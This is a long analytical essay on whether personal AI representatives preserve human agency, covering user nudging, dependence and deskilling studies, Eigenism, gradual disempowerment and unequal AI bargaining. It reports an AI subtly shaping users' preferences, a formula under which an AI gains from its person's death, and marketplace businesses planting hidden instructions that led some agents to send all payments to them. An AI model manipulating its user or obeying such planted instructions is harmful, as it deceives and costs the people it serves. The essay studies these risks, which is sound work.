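They illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally rewarding on average. When the person's liking for each option drifts at random, the person keeps using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most, and slightly raises that option's value to the person. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but one option eventually crowds out the rest.

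Nudges this small can matter because they all push in the same direction. Random steps of size 1 mostly cancel out, and after *n* steps they typically add up to about √*n*, or 100 after 10,000 steps. Nudges of 1/200 towards the same option add up to *n*/200, or 50 over the same 10,000 steps, so the AI's total influence is about half that of chance. Worse, the simulated person earned more reward with the AI than without it, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

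But the researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so the result shows what a steady nudge could do but doesn't show that an AI would learn to give one. The premise about simple, predictable intentions is therefore the most doubtful. An AI gains from simplifying its user only if training rewards it for results over a long period. If training scores each answer separately, the AI gets no reward for making next month's requests easier. Still, companies that want to keep their customers have a reason to train for the long term.

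There is better evidence that AI can influence what people think. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show that the change lasted or that anyone's aims became narrower.

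Mitelut and colleagues propose measuring agency by adding up the value of the goals open to a person, with a penalty for any that lose value. Suppose someone could become a teacher, a nurse or an engineer, and each path is worth 5. An AI's advice would raise engineering to 14 and lower the other two to 1 each. The plain total would rise from 15 to 16, which would count as an improvement. If the penalty is to give no credit to goals that have lost value, the total would fall to 14, and the AI should withhold the advice.

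This addresses a real danger, but people close off options whenever they commit to something. Training as a surgeon rules out most other careers, and an AI with a heavy penalty might advise against it. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to take on more of this evaluation as they advance, because people can't predict the long-term effects well enough. The AI would then judge how much freedom its user needs. As a first step, they suggest checking an AI's proposals against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would rule out slavery but help little with career advice.

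### Three tests

The definition of agency suggests three tests for any decision that involves an AI: whether the person could refuse, whether they could understand the decision well enough to base a refusal on reasons, and whether they formed their aims without the AI steering them.

The test about aims has to allow some influence, because everyone gets aims from parents, friends and books. An AI that tells its user about a profession they had never heard of may change what they want by giving them a good reason. An AI steers its user when it instead relies on methods such as flattery or hiding the alternatives. A reasonable check is whether the person would keep the aim after learning how the AI had influenced it.

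Suppose an accountant has used the same AI for three years. It recommends a job at a bank, negotiates the salary and accepts the offer for her.

| What the AI does | What she needs in order to refuse | What she needs in order to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the job | Other openings, and a way to search without the AI | Why it ranked this job first and what it left out |
| Negotiates | Limits she set in advance, or a way to stop it | A record of what it offered in her name |
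| Accepts | A final say, or time to withdraw | The pay, the duties and any restrictions, in plain words |

Being able to refuse is of little use if refusing does a person too much harm. If other candidates' agents accept offers within minutes, an accountant who wants a night to think may never get a job. She also can't refuse a job she never hears about. As Ferreira points out, an agent that is always present has to judge for itself whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent. If it discards 39 of 40 openings without mentioning them, she can turn down only the one it recommends. Revoking the agent's authority wouldn't necessarily cancel a contract it had already signed.

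She doesn't have to follow every move in the negotiation, any more than a client follows everything a lawyer does. But she should know what she is giving up. If the contract bars her from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves, she needs to know that before she can sensibly accept or refuse it.

The accountant's aims are the hardest part to test, because she could pass the tests on refusal and understanding and still be choosing something the AI had led her to want. Suppose she used to care most about free evenings, and after three years of daily suggestions about pay and promotion she cares most about salary. Her old messages would show that she had changed, but not whether the AI was the cause, since she might also have had a child or grown more ambitious. She would have more reason to suspect the AI if its supplier collected a fee from the bank. She could give another company's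 AI both her old and new priorities and ask which jobs suit each, which would at least show how much the change matters.

### What people with brain implants report

A speech implant can do well on all three tests. The user can choose not to try to speak and can check the words on a screen, and the user's aims don't come from the implant. The main risk is that the language model correcting the decoder's output could replace an unusual word with a more likely one. The user therefore needs a chance to stop a sentence before the device speaks it.

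*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes autonomy among the problems that implants could raise for healthy people, but the available reports come from patients. For a study published in 2019, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The device only gave advice, so they still decided what to do. The study found that the implant could strengthen people's sense of control and of who they were, but could also cause severe distress and a feeling of having lost control.

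One woman in the trial came to regard the device as part of herself. Surgeons removed it after the company behind it ran out of money, although she wanted to keep it. Her experience fits the idea of the extended mind well, but she had no effective way to refuse the removal.

These interviews are good evidence of how people felt and weaker evidence of how much control they had. Mitelut and colleagues stress that the two can differ. Six people are far too few to show how common either reaction is.

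Implants that stimulate the brain raise a harder problem, because they can change what people want. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who could move when his stimulator was on, but became manic and ran up large debts. With it off, he could think clearly but was confined to bed. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

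The doctors could switch off the stimulator and ask him the question without its influence. But turning off the accountant's AI wouldn't make her the person she would have been after three years without it.

### Could a shared history make an AI protect its person?

Most of these tests are easier for a person to pass if their AI wants them to. In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) proposes a way to give the AI a reason to care. Eigenism treats identity as a pattern of information, including memories, relationships and values, that different beings can carry to different degrees. On this view, an AI that shared years of private history with someone would share part of its identity with them, and would protect them partly out of self-interest.

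In this theory, an agent tries to maximise

*S = Σ c × w*

Here *w* is a being's wellbeing and *c*, its connectedness, is its share of the agent's pattern. If several beings carry the same piece of information, each gets only part of the credit for it, so generic knowledge counts for little and private memories count for a lot. A model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike has almost no connection to any of them. Hendrycks therefore treats personalisation and privacy as safety features.

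He estimates, purely for illustration, that a close AI companion could carry 7 per cent of a person's identity, compared with 9.3 per cent for a spouse and 2 per cent for a best friend. But an AI's reason to protect someone depends on how much of the AI's identity that person carries, and he gives no estimate for that.

The main objection is that shared history gives an AI this reason only if it already cares about whatever carries its pattern. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about this, but doesn't prove it. Even people who have shared most of their lives sometimes treat each other terribly. If developers have to train the AI to care, they still face the alignment problem.

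The formula can also wrongly imply that an AI is better off without its person. Suppose an AI holds its entire pattern, and its person also holds 40 per cent of it as shared memories. They split the credit for those memories equally, so the AI's connectedness is 0.8 and the person's is 0.2. If the AI's wellbeing is 10 and the person's is 5, the total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If the person dies and the AI keeps the memories, its connectedness rises to 1 and the total rises to 10.

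Hendrycks could reply that part of the AI's identity exists only in the person, or that losing the person would damage the AI's wellbeing. He also expects other AIs to distrust one that discards its partner. These replies could reverse the result, but shared memories wouldn't be enough to protect the person, because the protection would then depend on how the AI valued the person and what other AIs did.

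The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* attacks the ethics more generally, arguing that people should help their families for their families' sake and that similarity isn't a good reason to care about someone. It also objects to splitting the credit among copies, because then torturing a million extra copies of someone would hardly matter. These objections are weaker against the safety proposal than against the ethics, since an AI could follow a bad moral theory and still be safe to live with.

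A person can also be protected without being the one who decides. Hendrycks compares the bond he hopes for to that between parents and an infant, in which the parents reorganise their lives around the wellbeing of someone far less intelligent than they are. The comparison gives good reason to think the strong can care for the weak, but parents also make nearly all of an infant's decisions.

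## Whether people who rely on AI keep their own judgement

Having the final say over an AI is little use to someone who can no longer judge what it proposes. A person is dependent on an AI when relying on it has left them unable or unwilling to judge or act without it. This can happen in three ways.

People may accept a wrong answer because checking takes effort and the AI sounds confident. They may lose a skill because the AI does the work that used to keep them in practice. Or they may hand over decisions about their own lives, such as whether to leave a partner, because they want the matter settled.

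Any of these can happen without the others. An accountant who accepts a wrong tax figure on her first day with an AI still knows how to calculate the right one. If the AI never makes a mistake, she could forget how to do the calculation without ever accepting a wrong answer. She could also check every figure herself and still let the AI decide whether she should get married.

### Accepting wrong answers

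Shaw and Nave (2026) ran the most direct experiments on this question, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it wasn't. They were more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

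Shaw and Nave describe adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny as "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, in which someone uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on about 53 per cent of these puzzles, so if it made no difference on the rest, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they used it.

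Deferring wasn't foolish either, since nobody had told them the chatbot would be wrong so often. If *p* is the share of puzzles it gets right, and people go on using it in the same way, they break even when

*71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8*

This gives a *p* of about 0.36, so even a chatbot that was wrong most of the time could have raised their scores. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI's judgement is better than the user's. The danger is greatest when the AI is wrong about something important and the user has no other warning.

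Rewards and immediate feedback only partly protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. In another of their experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and got immediate feedback, which few real decisions provide. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. But they got only 46 per cent of those puzzles right, against 64 per cent on a puzzle they did without the chatbot.

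Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a marketing professor's study of programmers, describes research by Jussupow and colleagues in which wrong AI advice led doctors, including experienced radiologists, to more wrong diagnoses than no advice did. It also describes experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. Groups working with AI then did much worse than groups without it, because people had stopped contributing knowledge the AI lacked. This could matter a lot if millions of people take advice from the same few models.

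### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. A doctor who gets used to the marks might search less carefully without them.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in a *Lancet* journal of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, across 1,443 procedures. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more people per hundred after AI was introduced.

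Patients were not assigned at random, so those examined without AI after a centre introduced it may have differed from those examined before. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the result.

A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change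 in either group.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, with a confidence interval from 11 to 47 per cent. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with an interval from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. A fall of between 11 and 24 per cent would fit both intervals. The AI also hadn't noticeably helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to rely on it.

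A smaller study suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But it covered only six doctors and was based on existing records.

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned some of them to use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest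 had neither.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gives only hints | 127% more | No difference |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the pupils who used the tutor learned no more than those who used pencil and paper. They scored much better in practice, and a teacher who took those scores as a sign of learning would have been wrong.

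*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects within about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults did 12 fraction problems, and some of them had an AI that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On three further problems, people who had used it got 57 per cent right and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group got 74 per cent right and skipped 11 per cent.

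That experiment was flawed because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and a weak participant could reach three by copying from the AI. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 76 against 89 per cent.

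Much of the gap probably came from reduced effort or missed practice rather than lost ability, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so some may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the AI. Liu and colleagues tested them straight away and don't know whether the effect lasts.

### When AI helps people learn

How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later got 65 per cent right, while those who asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar split among developers learning a new programming library. According to Yao's summary, AI lowered quiz scores on average, but developers who asked it for explanations still learned the library. People in both studies chose how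 to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* gives better evidence that AI can teach, because its 274 participants were randomly assigned. Those who got maths hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those who got no help improved by about 2 per cent. The control group had no tutor or textbook, though, so it was easy to outperform.

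Gains can also outlast access to the AI. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than they had before using it. Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by around 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise.

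In his own study, Yao looked for the difference over years by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, he found no significant slowdown. Those who reached one of these contests in the AI era tended to do better if their practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern, though that result was borderline. The qualifying rounds may select people who use AI well and screen out those who let it do their practice. But a programmer who is simply getting better would also solve more problems at the first attempt.

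Nobody yet knows how relying on AI affects judgement across whole populations. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI companies can see what people do with AI but not what they can do without it, while experiments measure unaided ability only in small groups. Fan proposes linking consenting users' AI usage records to independent tests of their skills.

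### Handing over decisions about one's own life

In October 2026, Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* reported fears that people will end up waiting for a machine to make their decisions. "Empty vessels" is the news site's phrase. The article draws mainly on a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which introduced the term "gradual disempowerment", and also on Shaw and Nave's work on cognitive surrender. Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument without measuring effects on people's minds, and Shaw and Nave measured those effects only on puzzles.

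Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, come closer to testing the fear in *Who's in Charge?*. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The AI rated each conversation none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that it could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

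For actions, "moderate" means a user regularly hands over significant decisions, and "severe" means they do so across many parts of life. In one group of conversations, users asked 50 to 100 times or more what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote the messages, including the emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before replying.

| What the AI could distort | Rated severe | Rated moderate or severe |
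|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 210 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | About 1 in 190 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 110 |

The severe rates come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. The last column divides the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed at those two levels by 1.5 million. Very few people hand over most of their lives to AI, but regularly handing over some important decisions is around 50 times as common. The risk also varies by subject, with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle rated moderate or severe for at least one danger, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

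These ratings measure the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

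In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post announcing the research, suspected that false alarms alone could produce rates this low. This is plausible, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag about 1,500 in this sample, more than the roughly 1,140 that the study's classifier rated severe for false beliefs. The study's classifier was within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but it could still have rated moderate cases as severe.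 The expressions of regret are harder to dismiss, and the true number of regrets is probably higher, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot.

The researchers also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They can't tell whether users were becoming more dependent or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Can people safely give up judging their own aims?

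People have given up plenty of skills without much harm. Sharma and colleagues use the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can do now that they have satellite navigation. They don't count losing this skill as disempowering, because a person without it can still see the world accurately, know what matters to them and act on it.

People can safely leave navigation to a device partly because its failures are obvious. A sailor who can't read the stars can still see that the harbour isn't where the device showed it. Another reason is that few other skills depend on navigation. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are different, because pupils who never master them will struggle with algebra even if they always have a calculator.

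Judging one's own aims meets neither condition. If an AI advises someone to leave their partner, no external result will show whether the advice was right. The person has to ask whether the life they now have is one they want, which takes the same judgement they handed to the AI. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" could still tell that the messages didn't sound like them. Without that sense, they would have felt no regret and might have given the conversation a thumbs-up.

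But people have always taken advice about how to live from parents, priests and friends, and many are better off for it. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself. Someone who keeps choosing partners who treat them badly may learn more about what they want by talking to a patient AI than by starting another bad relationship.

It is also unclear whether this kind of judgement fades without use. The experiments on skills used fractions, reading and school maths, which have right answers. Researchers could assign people to use AI a lot or a little, ask them to make personal choices without it, and check a year later whether they still stood by those choices. Until someone does this, the case that this judgement fades rests on the plausible but unproven idea that people find out what they want partly by choosing and living with the results. That is still a good reason to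 be more careful with this skill than with navigation.

### Designs meant to limit dependence

Withholding the answer has the best evidence, thanks to the Turkish trial. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning. The mentor asked about strategy and wasn't allowed to supply answers. This approach suits a classroom, where the answer is only a means of learning, but it suits an AI representative much less, because a person who needs a contract checked by noon wants the result.

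In another design, users write down their own answer before they see the AI's. They will then notice if the AI disagrees, and have to decide who is right. Yao cites a finding that doctors thought more critically when an AI contradicted their own assessment, and more shallowly when it agreed. The AI can only contradict doctors who have already formed an assessment.

In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two other ways of making people think first, including a delay before the AI's advice appeared. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoyed thinking hard.

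Clinicians who make their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's may lose little accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, those who did scored only 3 points lower than those who saw the AI's diagnosis first, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The trial measured only how well clinicians did with the AI, so it can't show whether diagnosing first preserves their skill.

An AI can also comment on the user's own work instead of producing a draft. Yao describes an experiment on writing advertisements in which feedback from a language model improved non-experts' work, while experts' advertisements got worse when a model wrote the copy.

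Before giving an opinion on a personal decision, an AI could help users work out what they value, or ask whether they want an opinion at all. Ordinary training may not teach it to do this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts how good an answer is and is used to train an AI, on 360 prompts designed to invite overreach. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how likely Claude was to take over the user's judgement.

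All of these designs involve something users may not like. Pupils have to use the tutor their school provides, but adults can switch to an AI that just gives them answers. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to offload remains. A person could choose restrictions in advance and have their representative enforce them, much as people put savings where they can't easily spend them. Regular work without AI would at least show them what they could still do.

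### How dependence could feed on itself

Each of these effects could make the next one worse. Someone who delegates more gets less practice, so they become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. They also find unaided work harder, which makes delegating more attractive.

Suppose an AI makes 5 mistakes in every 100 answers, and its user catches 4 of them. After a year with little practice, the user catches only 2 and misses 3. Because they notice half as many mistakes as before, the AI appears to have become twice as reliable, so checking it less seems justified.

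A small change could start the process. Imagine a programmer who has to do 30 tasks a month unaided to stay in practice, and who hands another 5 to AI whenever their skill slips. If they do 35 a month unaided, they keep their skill. But if one busy month takes them down to 25, their skill slips and they do 20 the next month, then 15, and within five months they do none.

There is some evidence for each step. The Turkish pupils who relied on a chatbot learned less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored lower on a short intelligence test were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more consulted it more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder each time. Yao cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI stopped paying attention,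 deferred to it and stopped improving.

Nobody has followed the same people through the whole loop, though. The link between intelligence and deference comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that anyone became worse at checking through lack of practice. The call-centre workers kept their gains when the AI broke down, and the Norwegian doctors were about as good as before when they stopped using it. In work where failures are obvious, such as when a program crashes, people also find out when they have stopped checking properly.

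A more accurate AI could make the loop less harmful without ending it. Suppose the AI's mistakes fall from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, while the share the user catches falls from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. The user then misses 0.6 mistakes per 100, down from 1. If the mistakes are accidental, the user may be better off overall. But they are worse off if the supplier has deliberately biased the AI, because they have lost the ability to notice the bias and the AI's good record gives them no reason to look for it.

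## Whether loyal representatives protect people from states and companies

Even if every AI representative were perfectly loyal and everyone who had one kept their own judgement, people could still lose influence to states and companies, because those would have loyal AI too.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. Even a government that holds no elections needs its nurses to come to work, so nurses have some influence over it.

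If AI did the work better and more cheaply, people would lose the influence they get from being needed. Employers who kept people on would lose business to those who didn't. Harmful ideas could also spread further, because a culture would no longer become poorer if it left its people unable to work.

These losses would make each other worse. If voters wanted a law to protect jobs, companies could use profits from automation to lobby against it and change voters' minds. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually struggle to get even basic necessities, and that humanity might die out.

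Governments could also neglect people they no longer needed, which is why Drago and Laine compared AI to oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would become destitute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place first.

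### Why Kulveit thinks representatives aren't enough

Kulveit and colleagues suggested AI delegates as one remedy, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) explains why he expects them to help only marginally.

Kulveit imagines, for illustration, that people have 60 per cent of the power to act in the world, while companies and states have 20 per cent each. Giving every person an AI would clearly raise the people's share only if companies and states had no AIs of their own. He finds it strange to hope for a personal representative in a world where the US government and the AI companies have none.

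States and companies would probably have stronger AI than an individual, because they can pay for more computing. Someone who sues a large company today already faces better lawyers, but another human can sometimes outthink them. Once both sides think with computers, the company's advantage is no longer limited by what human lawyers can do. Kulveit would expect his own cheap model to lose to the best one a company could run.

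Suppose a customer has a $10,000 claim against a company that faces 10,000 similar claims. Losing the first case could cost the company $100 million. If each side spends 1 per cent of its stake on computing for its AI, the customer spends $100 and the company spends $1 million.

Companies might also gain more from switching to AI than people would. A single brain already does a good job of running a person, but a company depends on thousands of people who lose information and wait for each other's decisions. AI could remove much of this loss and delay.

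Even if nobody could buy a stronger AI, a company could run many copies that shared information and worked towards the same aims. Each individual's representative would serve a different person, so the representatives would have to negotiate before acting together. Kulveit concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens".

The least certain part of this argument is how much of an advantage a stronger AI would have. Kulveit has no theory of how differences in thinking power affect negotiations, and his group cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of money. The size of the advantage must depend on the dispute. If a company has charged someone twice for the same train ticket, a cheap AI can prove it as well as an expensive one. A dispute over what caused a patient's injury gives the stronger AI much more opportunity to argue its case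 better.

### How a small advantage adds up

A modest advantage in growth can give institutions most of the wealth if it lasts. Suppose individuals start with 60 units of wealth and institutions with 40. The individuals' wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the institutions' by 8 per cent. After 20 years, the individuals have 60 × 1.04²⁰, or 131, and the institutions have 40 × 1.08²⁰, or 186. The individuals' share has fallen from 60 per cent to about 41 per cent, although their wealth has more than doubled.

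With equal returns, the individuals would have kept their 60 per cent, as strategy-stealing promises.

| Institutions' yearly growth (individuals' is 4%) | Individuals' share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 58% | 55% | 51% |
| 6% | 55% | 51% | 41% |
| 8% | 51% | 41% | 25% |

Size alone can give large investors much higher returns than small ones. The economist Thomas Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, US university endowments under $100 million earned an average of 6.2 per cent a year after inflation, while those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent. Large investors can afford specialists and can buy things that small ones can't, such as whole companies. Better AI could widen the gap, and states can also change the tax rules in their own favour.

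Ordinary spending has the same effect. If a household earns 8 per cent on its savings and spends half of the return, its wealth grows by only 4 per cent, however good its representative is at investing.

The example is too simple in one way, because people own companies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI does all the work but earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Some of the institutions' 40 per cent would then belong to individuals, but mostly to a small minority, since the richest tenth of American households own around nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Davidson also expects economic power to become much more concentrated.

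### What happens when unequal agents bargain

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models haggle over cars, electronics and property for up to 30 rounds. The researchers gave both models the retail price, but gave the budget only to the buyer and the estimated wholesale cost only to the seller.

In the baseline, a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with a copy of itself. Weaker models paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than the baseline when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and got 7 to 14 per cent less when they sold to it. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property dominated these figures. One of the weaker models, GPT-3.5, was already old.

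Paying even 2 per cent more matters to someone with little to spare. A household that earns $50,000 after tax and spends $45,000 saves $5,000 a year. If it pays 2 per cent more for everything, it saves only $4,100, a fall of 18 per cent.

The larger loss for sellers is more worrying, because people mostly buy goods but sell their labour. A representative that accepted a salary 10 per cent too low would cost the person it represents far more than one that overpaid slightly for a car. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test job negotiations, so the size of that loss is a guess.

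Weaker models also made basic mistakes. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Some models told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the listed price.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated whole markets instead of single negotiations, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI. The study didn't test strong agents haggling against weak ones, but it found other ways for a richer side to win.

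Speed was the biggest advantage. Customers' agents took the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third, so the fastest business typically had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This happened with every model, including the best. A restaurant that could afford faster computing would win customers even if its food was worse.

The researchers also had businesses try to cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small models often sent all their payments to a business that used hidden instructions. People who could afford only a cheap agent would therefore be easier to cheat as well as to outbargain.

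Neither study had human customers, so neither can show whether the losers would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to showing this. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two, everyone had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

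For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20, so the advantage was 12 to 13 per cent either way. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 being fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its results, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

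The participants' overall preferences are less clear. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what they got with Opus. That is not significantly different from chance, but significance would have required at least 20, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Participants were also trading cheap things with colleagues, and people would probably examine a deal over a salary or a house more closely.

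All three experiments gave each side one agent at a time, but a company can run thousands. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of agents as a separate advantage from their quality, because many agents can try different approaches at once. The benefit shrinks if the agents are too alike, so a thousand identical copies wouldn't give a company a thousand times the advantage.

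### People with nothing to bargain with

A good negotiator is most useful to someone who has something to offer. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked how a representative could help a manual worker whom robots had completely outclassed. If an employer can rent a robot for $2 an hour, it won't pay a person more than that for the same work, however well the person's AI negotiates.

The commenter also saw a problem with timing. While AI is limited, it helps skilled users most, and large companies and governments employ skilled people full time. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, it will already have taken away most workers' bargaining power.

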